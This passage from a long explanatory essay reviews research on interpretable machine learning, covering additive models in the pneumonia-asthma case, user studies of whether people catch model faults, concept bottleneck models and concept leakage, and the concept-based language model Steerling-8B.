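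Two decades later, this caution would have meant giving up much less accuracy. Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the old datasets, which described 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, by 46 features. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849. The additive model, which included ten terms for pairs of features, scored 0.858. It also predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, but a doctor could remove that effect by setting one term to zero or redrawing it.

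Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. The usual accuracy test can't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set received intensive care, just like those in the training set. Spotting it takes someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma and how they will use the score.

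### What readers missed, and what they read in

The additive model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it earlier. The 1990s team had not recognised either problem. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about this work, the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nothing alerted the team. Finding the asthma rule was therefore partly luck. If the project's logistic regression included chest pain, the team could have read its weight, but nobody objected to it.

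A strange curve can also expose a fault in the data. The additive model's curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat in the middle. The researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero, which was the value recorded for 91% of patients.

This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They explained its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than presenting the whole model. A doctor can check such a list, but will miss a bad term that doesn't affect any of the patients he or she looks at.

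During Rudin's work on New York manholes, her team kept talking with power engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the old records and led the team to refine the problem it was trying to solve. Rudin concludes that interpretability made the work more accurate overall. She doesn't report how many faults the engineers found, or whether they would have found them just by looking at the records.

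People can also read too much into a model. When Breiman showed Colorado judges his tree of court delays, he deliberately didn't comment on the split that separated District N, but one judge still blamed its delays on the people who worked there.

Breiman told the story to show how easy trees are to understand, and the judge did read the split correctly as a difference in delay. But he also took it as proof of something he already believed about his colleagues, which the split didn't show. District N might have had more complicated cases or too few judges, and the tree could only use what was in the court records. A doctor who expected asthma to be harmless might have accepted the asthma rule just as quickly.

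### Data scientists and planted faults

Stories like these can't show how often readers miss faults, because undiscovered faults go unreported. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, deliberately planted some. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used altered US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six saw the curves of an additive model, and the other five saw charts from SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Six of the questions each concerned a common problem, and participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

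| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The age of 10% of high earners had been replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same information about education appeared in two features | 3 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Three different names meant "federal employee" | 1 |

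On average, each person noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The two that most people noticed hardly required a chart, since anyone can guess that data from 1994 may be out of date. The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38 on the chart, but seven of the 11 people accepted it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked the average ages and was reassured when they agreed with the chart, although both came from the same corrupted data.

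The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, and those with additive charts were more sceptical than those with SHAP charts. People also read the additive charts more accurately. But few in any group mentioned a specific suspicion, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned towards putting the model into use, with no significant difference between those who saw the rearranged names and those who didn't.

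A later experiment suggests that charts can make people less careful. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar income data and a model trained on it. People given the charts of an additive model spent about four minutes on the questions and got 44% right. A control group without ready-made charts, who had to find or write code for some of what they needed, spent about 20 minutes and got 59% right. Three other groups used explanation tools, two of them interactive, and got 41% to 42% right.

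The control group also used more hints, but so did the groups with interactive tools, so hints probably don't explain the difference. Some of the wrong answers looked right at a glance on a chart, which put hasty readers at a disadvantage. That seems a fair test, because a hasty reader of the asthma rule would be at a disadvantage too.

Readable models make it possible to find faults, but a quick review isn't likely to find them. People found faults in medical and engineering projects where they knew the subject and had time to ask about odd results, but missed them in short sessions with unfamiliar data. The fairest test of whether experts can find faults reliably would give doctors a medical model with planted faults and plenty of time to review it, and no experiment here did that.

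### Noticing one wrong prediction

A loan officer or doctor usually sees one case at a time and must decide whether to trust the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this decision in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw a linear formula with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a formula with eight features, or only the price that one of these models predicted. All the models gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

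People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole country. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

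The formula probably took up people's attention, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw a formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A bank or hospital could easily try both remedies. For example, a loan officer could record a judgement before seeing the score, and a program could flag unusual applicants.

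The researchers had designed the odd apartments by reading the formula. They saw that it put a high value on extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, and worked out where it would fail. Seeing the weights therefore helped people looking for a fault in the model but hindered people pricing one apartment after another.

These participants weren't estate agents, and a formula is only one way to show people how a model works. A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that detects named concepts and then bases its prediction only on them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models with 705 members of the public. In the first study, the model used six concepts, including time pressure and a request to reply, to predict whether an email was fraudulent. Each person judged ten emails, and the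 model was wrong about two of them.

People were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show that seeing the concepts helped overall. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

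This is the opposite of what happened with the apartments, possibly because people can check a concept against the case. Someone who reads "time pressure" can look for it in the email, whereas nothing about an apartment shows whether $350,000 per bathroom is reasonable. If that is right, a loan officer will catch more errors by comparing an applicant's listed late payments with her bank statements than by studying the points assigned to each one. The *read* control would also work best when people use it with *correct*.

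### Knowing what to change

Someone who finds a fault still has to decide how to correct it. Doctors knew that asthma should raise the risk, but not by how much. They couldn't estimate the increase from the records, which contained few people with asthma who had gone without intensive care. Refitting the other terms after the edit is usually sensible, but here it could bring the error back, because wheezing was also among the 46 features and the algorithm could use it as a proxy for asthma.

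Doctors' knowledge was also less precise than the data where the data were sound. For the 1990s project, medical experts had carefully divided measurements such as age into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues made the additive model use those ranges instead of fitting its own curves, its score fell by about 0.01.

Experts can still improve a model by choosing its features and data. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers ten minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes. Half could remove features and set limits on the values to include, such as the highest plausible blood pressure, while the other half could only choose among automatic corrections. Of those who worked by hand, 84% made the model more accurate, compared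 with 67% of those who used automatic corrections.

It isn't clear how much of this came from medical knowledge. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly, so some may have improved it by trial and error, and the study had no comparison group without medical training. A more serious problem is that the study judged the changes by the model's accuracy. Raising the predicted risk for people with asthma would probably have lowered the pneumonia model's accuracy on the old records, so the most important edit in the field would count as a failure by this measure.

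*Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system in which people write a small decision tree and a program suggests improvements. One participant's tree started at 66% accuracy. Four edits by the program raised it to 72%, and further rounds of joint editing raised it to 74%. Most of the gain came from the program, which again could optimize only for accuracy.

Correcting one case should be easier than repairing a whole model, because the right answer is often visible in the case itself. Simulations suggest that such corrections can help a lot. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested models that diagnose cancer from named concepts in medical images, replacing every wrong concept with the right one. Scores rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcium deposits and 0.139 for lung nodules. But the wrong concepts were already identified in the simulations, and a radiologist would have to find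 them.

Members of the public can catch some errors. Bogani and colleagues found that people mainly changed concepts that the model had got wrong. Being able to change concepts could make people more accurate than seeing only the model's answer, but only if the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people used the option. Those who used it may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit.

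There is much less evidence from specialists. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each, with help from a model that was right about seven of the ten. Seven participants changed at least one concept. They made 93 changes, about half to explore how the model would react rather than to correct a clear mistake. Only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. In a larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a similar model. Overall, seeing and changing concepts led people to agree with the model more often but didn't make them significantly more accurate, and their trust in it was sometimes misplaced.

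All 12 skin specialists could see and change the concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have diagnosed the photographs worse without the concepts. None of these studies followed real patients, and none shows that clinicians made better decisions because they could edit a feature or correct a concept.

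## Do named concepts mean what their names say?

The 12 skin specialists used a concept bottleneck model, the best-known attempt to give image networks features that people can name. Some language models, such as Steerling-8B, have a similar design. A bottleneck gives people control only if the number for each concept measures what the concept's name describes. Often that number also contains other information.

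### From pixels to concepts to a prediction

Researchers were building models that predicted concepts first by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea by showing how to turn almost any network into such a model. One part, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept values *c*. Another part, *f*, turns the list into the prediction *y*:

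*x* → *c* = *g*(*x*) → *y* = *f*(*c*).

Since *f* never sees the pixels, anything that affects the prediction has to pass through the list.

Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as the usual label for the outcome, so training can penalise two kinds of error. Writing *ĉ* and *ŷ* for the model's values, the losses for one image are

concept loss = *L*(*ĉ*₁, *c*₁) + … + *L*(*ĉ*ₖ, *c*ₖ)

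task loss = *L*(*ŷ*, *y*).

For a graded quantity, *L* can be the squared error. For a yes–no concept, *L* is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If an X-ray shows a bone spur, *L* is 0.11 when the model gives the spur a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives 0.2.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- *Independent*: *g* learns from the concept loss, and *f* learns separately from the true concept labels. The parts first work together when someone uses the model.
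- *Sequential*: *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, so it can adapt to *g*'s usual errors.
- *Joint*: both learn at once, by minimising task loss + *λ* × concept loss. A large *λ* keeps the concepts close to their labels. With *λ* near zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the names at all.

They tested these on knee X-rays, with ten graded concepts that radiologists use to judge arthritis, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes–no attributes such as wing colour.

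| Training | Knees: typical error in the severity grade (0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists grade severity using the same concepts. On the bird task, every bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network. The joint model came closest because its training could adjust the concepts to suit the task.

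A concept layer can also make a network less dependent on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the species wrong, compared with 48–50% for the bottlenecks. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a weaker clue to them than to the species. The bottlenecks still made about twice as many errors as they did on normal photographs.

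### Correcting a concept

Suppose a small model predicts severe arthritis from three concepts: a narrowed joint space (*c*₁), a bone spur (*c*₂) and smooth joint surfaces (*c*₃). Its score, in log-odds, is

score = 2*c*₁ + 1.5*c*₂ − *c*₃ − 2.

For one X-ray, *g* gives the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 2 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.50. A radiologist notices a spur that *g* missed and sets *c*₂ to 1, which raises the score to 1.2 and the probability to about 0.77. She has corrected an input to the model, as a loan officer can correct a wrongly recorded late payment.

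Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error for the knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its *f* had learned from true values. But a joint model with a *λ* of 0.01 made slightly larger errors after the corrections. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that corrections generally worked best with independent training. On a collection of skin photographs, corrections increased the errors of models trained in the other ways.

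Correcting a concept's value to the true one can make the prediction worse if *f* used other information in the original value.

### Concept leakage

*g* might give a bone spur the value 0.59 when the arthritis is severe and 0.51 when it is mild. A radiologist would read both values as "present", but *f* can learn that 0.59 goes with severe disease. The value then carries information that the words "bone spur" don't describe, which researchers call *concept leakage*. If the radiologist confirms the spur by setting the value to 1, she erases the difference between 0.51 and 0.59, and *f* loses information it relied on.

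Joint training encourages leakage, because *g* can lower the task loss by encoding extra information about the label for *f* to use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined what the concepts responded to in an image and concluded that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage happens even when *g* is trained without any information about the task.

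The task was to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, so *f* should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, even though *g* had finished training before *f* started.

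*g*'s probability for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it can get a slightly higher probability. Two such probabilities give a rough position for each image, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places.

Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the signs. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third. A network given the two true signs scored 0.875 for ranking (1 is perfect), the best possible with only those signs. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have contained information about the third sign.

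This undermines the *read* control. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model in which the value for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. A doctor can't conclude that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data, because the value may predict the disease for some other reason. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. But the researchers found that even a modest number of meaningless yes–no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about the images.

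### Measuring it

Most measures of leakage use mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*),

the information that the decimal values *ĉ* give about the label to someone who already knows the yes–no values *c*. In the bone-spur example, suppose half the patients with spurs have severe arthritis. Knowing that a spur is present leaves the severity of these patients completely open, while 0.51 or 0.59 settles it, so the leakage among them is one bit.

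The extra information can also be about another concept, for instance if the value for "bone spur" reveals whether the joint space is narrow. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) scores leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts separately. Such quantities are hard to estimate from limited data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that followed the trends built into artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

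In a more practical test from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be relying on something other than the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage can be benign because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", for example, a model with a strict bottleneck will have difficulty recognising reptiles. Leakage can be benign provided that training also makes the model predict well when someone has set every concept to its true value.

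That would suit a doctor who mainly wants accurate diagnoses and the ability to correct them, but the doctor still couldn't see what else had influenced a diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse leaving out useful concepts with using unlisted information. A strict bottleneck with a short list will make more mistakes, but its *f* uses only what is on the list, and somebody checking the model needs to know that.

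### Who picks the concepts

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work: ten concepts for each of the 36,369 knee X-rays means almost 364,000 labels. Good concepts can save some of this work, since a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. But few datasets with concept labels exist. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020, 72 of which used the same bird photographs. All ten of the most popular datasets had some flaw, such as missing labels or concepts that people would judge differently.

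One alternative is to look for the concepts inside a finished network. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the birds, they got 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. Finding a concept this way also doesn't show how to change it without changing other concepts.

Developers have therefore begun to automate the choice, as Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues describe in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026). Typically a language model suggests concepts, often given only the class names, and a network trained to match pictures with text estimates how well each image fits each concept. Nobody has to label the concepts by hand, but the estimates are noisy and the list may miss concepts that distinguish the images in a particular dataset.

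In Cagliyan and colleagues' own method, one model describes each image in words, a program deletes any class names, and a second model makes the prediction from the text alone. The captions are easy to read and edit, and the researchers call the method free of leakage by construction. But a captioning model that recognises a robin could mention a red breast that the photograph doesn't show. The caption would then include the model's guess about the species, presented as an observation.

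*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) names its concepts only after choosing them. It starts with an ordinary network, the "teacher", and a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the teacher's internal values as a few active patterns out of thousands. An algorithm then builds a short list of these patterns. In each round, it finds the images on which the list reproduces the teacher's output worst and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. On images of everyday objects, for example, round 11 added a pattern for a toothed chain, which helped to recognise chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. A program then names the chosen patterns by editing images to see what each one responds to.

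This worked well on most of six image datasets. The bottleneck roughly matched its teacher's accuracy, and on five of the datasets it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a model that used all the active patterns. The exception was skin lesions, the only medical dataset. The bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its best accuracy there and more than twice as many to reach 98%, which would be a lot for a dermatologist to check.

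Stammer and colleagues warn that the algorithm picks concepts that agree with the teacher model, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher identifies pneumonia by a hospital's metal marker, a faithful bottleneck will include the marker. A short list of concepts makes this easier to spot, but someone still has to check the list, and they could miss the marker if the program named it "bright corner".

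### When corrections help

To find out how much the source of the concepts matters, Skirzyński and colleagues invented a task in which they knew the rule behind the labels. Models had to distinguish two types of cartoon robot by body parts, such as the shape of their feet and whether they had knees. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a standard bottleneck before and after corrections. The corrections were either free of mistakes or made by a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time.

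| Source of the concepts | No corrections | All corrected, no mistakes | At most one corrected by the expert | All corrected by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by an image–text network | 71.9% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |
| A language model's suggestions | 72.7% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 55.4% |

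With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck beat the ordinary network by about four points. With the annotators' list, it never matched the ordinary network. The annotators' sample contained only six of the ten foot types, so an expert using their list had no concepts to correct for the other four, which appeared on 40% of the test robots. After every correction, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar ones.

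In the last two rows, using the true concept values made the model much less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the model's own concept values to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding didn't change the model's answer on any concept, so the models had been relying on the decimals. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

The expert's results matter more for practice than those with perfect corrections, since doctors also make mistakes. Letting this expert correct one concept helped more than letting them correct every concept, because the procedure starts with the concept most likely to change the prediction. Later corrections increasingly replace correct values with the expert's answers, which are wrong a fifth of the time. Even at its best, the bottleneck with the expert's corrections was barely more accurate than the ordinary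 network alone.

It also matters which concepts the expert gets wrong. A language model that made the corrections was right on 80% of the concepts overall, the same as the simulated expert, but it could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model's corrections achieved 11% of the possible improvement, compared with 42% for the simulated expert's.

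### Removing, ordering and grounding concepts

Correcting a concept fixes only one case. A model that relies on something it shouldn't, such as the beach behind a seabird, will make the same mistake on the next photograph. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a method that lets an expert mark such concepts for deletion. Deletion alone isn't enough, because the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, much as a neighbourhood can stand in for a variable deleted from a scorecard. The model may also have ignored useful concepts while it could rely on the beach.

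Their method therefore retrains the model on reweighted images. A small classifier looks at pairs consisting of an image's values for the unwanted concepts and its label, and estimates the probability *η* that a pair comes from a shuffled copy of the data, in which beaches and seabirds are unrelated. The image's weight is

*η* / (1 − *η*).

A seabird on a beach is typical of the real data, so it might have an *η* of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. A seabird on grass might have an *η* of 0.8 and a weight of 4, so it counts sixteen times as much. Retraining with such weights and with altered images raised accuracy by up to 26% on the group of images that a model handled worst. This kind of retraining is close to a scorecard's *exclude* control, though the expert must first recognise the unwanted concept.

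Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the effort of checking. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, they arrange concepts so that the most informative come first and near-duplicates come late. After "red breast", for instance, "beak shape" is more useful than "red chest". They train the model to predict from the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. On the birds, the model was right 41% of the time with 8 concepts, 63% with 16, 72% with 32 and 73% with all 112. An expert could therefore ignore most of the list with little loss of accuracy.

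Chen and colleagues' theoretical claim is weaker than it sounds. The expected number of concepts an expert must check grows only with the logarithm of the total if, whenever the list becomes *r* times longer, the chance of having to check that far falls to 1/*r* of what it was. If the list doubles, for example, the chance must halve. In the bird data, they estimated that it fell only to 0.96 of what it was. By their own theorem, the work would then grow almost in proportion to the number of concepts.

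None of this shows whether a concept named "bone spur" actually represents bone spurs. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses that directly by tying concepts to *prototypes*, pieces of training images that anyone can look at. The model matches each part of a new image to the most similar prototype and adopts the concepts listed for that prototype. "Red" then means that part of the image looks like one of the prototypes listed as red. The model passes on only yes-or-no concept values, which limits leakage.

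A person can go through the table of pictures and concepts and fix the mistakes. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data in a test on coloured digits, and correcting the wrong entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. On photographs of faces, the model was slightly less accurate (83.0%) than a standard bottleneck (84.0%) or an ordinary network (84.7%).

Prototypes are the most direct answer so far to what a concept means, but an incomplete one, because a neural network judges which pictures are similar. If a prototype for "cloudy lung" also showed a metal marker, a radiologist could not tell which of the two the network was matching. Adding prototypes also makes the model more accurate but harder to check.

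### What a bottleneck gives back

*Correct* is the control that a bottleneck restores best, as long as the list of concepts is nearly complete, *f* was trained on true concept values, and the person making the corrections is usually right. Independent training meets the second condition, but its error rate on the birds was 6.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. The joint model's error rate was only 2.4 points higher, partly because the model distorted the concepts that people were supposed to control.

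People recover much of their ability to *define* features, because they choose the concepts and label the examples. But "bone spur" is whatever *g* has learned to detect, rather than something fixed by a counting rule, as "late payments" is. This also limits their ability to *read* the model. If *f* is a simple sum, a doctor can see exactly how much each value added to the score, but not what the value measures.

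*Constrain* is easy to apply to *f* but can backfire. Skirzyński and colleagues required that having knees never lower a robot's score, a plausible rule that was wrong. The rule made the model *more* accurate before corrections, because the model stopped using a concept that its detector could not reliably identify, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. But the rule also cut the benefit of correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

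Bottlenecks seem most worthwhile where people already define the outcome by a list of conditions, as with arthritis grades or a form that is valid only if every section is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a case like the form, using images of completed Sudoku grids, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. The models had to reach 99% accuracy on the grids they judged and could pass the rest to a person. The ordinary network could judge only 3% of the grids, while a standard bottleneck judged 80%. Small errors in the concepts still add up. If each of 27 detectors is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of grids will have at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, 56% will.

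## Can people choose the concepts inside a language model?

Ten concepts are enough to grade a knee X-ray, and 27 are enough to check a Sudoku grid. A language model has to write about tax law, knitting and everything else in its training data, so no expert could list the concepts it needs. The company Guide Labs instead had software list more than 33,000 concepts and then trained a language model to use them. Other groups train a model in the usual way and search it for concepts during or after training.

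### A list of 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

The researchers began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. An existing language model, Mistral Small, described each passage with 10 to 15 tags, such as "missing pet" or "missing dog". This produced 14 million different tags, which a clustering program sorted into 80,000 groups by meaning. Mistral Small scored how well the tags in each group belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 groups with low scores. Mistral Small then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts,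 such as "tenant-landlord legal relations". The researchers then trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to passages and ran it over the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

People chose very few of these concepts. The researchers wrote their own lists only for tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to AI alignment. These lists supplied about 126 of the 33,732 concepts in the final library, only eight of them about alignment. For the rest, people chose the documents, the instructions to Mistral Small and the cut-off scores. Science makes up 38% of the library because the documents contained a lot of it, not because anyone chose that share. Guide Labs also fixed the list before training, so a pharmacist who found an important concept missing could not simply add it to the finished model.

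### An exact sum

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, usually beginning with the one it is surest about. For each blank, 32 layers of the network produce an internal state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model turns *h* directly into a score for every word it might write. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

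*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The first part, *k*, comes from the known concepts. Each concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The second part, *u*, comes in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned in training without being given names for them. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains.

A word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it splits in the same way. Suppose the model is completing "Your landlord has to return the …" and gives "deposit" a score of 6.0. In this invented example, tenancy law contributes 2.5, a formal tone 0.3, the unknown concepts 2.4 and the residual 0.8. If a developer removes only the contribution of tenancy law, the score falls to 3.5. The odds of "deposit" against any word whose score stayed the same fall by a factor of *e*^2.5, or about 12.

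In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one word. That is not many more than the hundred or so numbers in a Fair, Isaac credit score, but somebody chose a name for each number on the scorecard.

The three parts add up exactly to *h* because the researchers define *ε* as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Similarly, a household budget divided into food, rent and "other" can have the right total even if some expenses are in the wrong category. To judge the split, we need to know how large *ε* is and whether the concepts are named correctly.

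Madsen and colleagues measure how much concepts contribute to each word's score by adding up the sizes of the contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, ignoring their signs. Concepts made up 88% of this total before the model learned to follow instructions and 89% afterwards. Because the measure counts known and unknown concepts together, it doesn't show how much came from concepts with names. It can also hide contributions that cancel out. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final score equals the residual.

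The researchers also trained a smaller version with no residual, and it was clearly worse at predicting text. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, it got about 31% right, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. Perhaps a model needs the residual more during training than afterwards.

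### Whether the names are right

The labels used in training show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which word. The model therefore estimates the probability of the concept at each word and combines the estimates:

*P*(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For three words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

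Training activations to match labels can make a model look readable even if the names are wrong. Because each concept's listed contribution is part of the exact sum that makes up the score, a concept can't appear to matter while having no effect. But its name can still be wrong or incomplete, which is concept leakage again. Madsen and colleagues accept this. In their example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the sum would still correctly show how much the concept affected each word.

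One of their experiments shows that performance tests could miss this problem. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's concept values with the values from the labels, which limits leakage. In small test models, they phased this out completely early in training. The models did just as well on language tests, but their concepts matched their names much less well. To measure the match, the researchers listed the words that each concept's vector promotes most and had Mistral Small rate how well they fit the name, from 1 to 5. The average was about 2.6, compared with 3.7 for models that kept using the labels half the time.

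The full model scored 3.77, and 3.81 after it had learned to follow instructions. On this scale, 3 means that many of the words are off-topic and 4 means that a few are. Mistral Small gave these scores and had also written the tags and names, so the scores could miss any mistake it makes consistently. The training labels were also imprecise. Mistral Small rated the relevance of the concepts that the smaller network had assigned to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

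The researchers also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept, using the ratio

lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word).

A word that makes up 0.2% of text about tenancy law but 0.01% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only lists of such words, suggested names and judged whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names people had written and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts.

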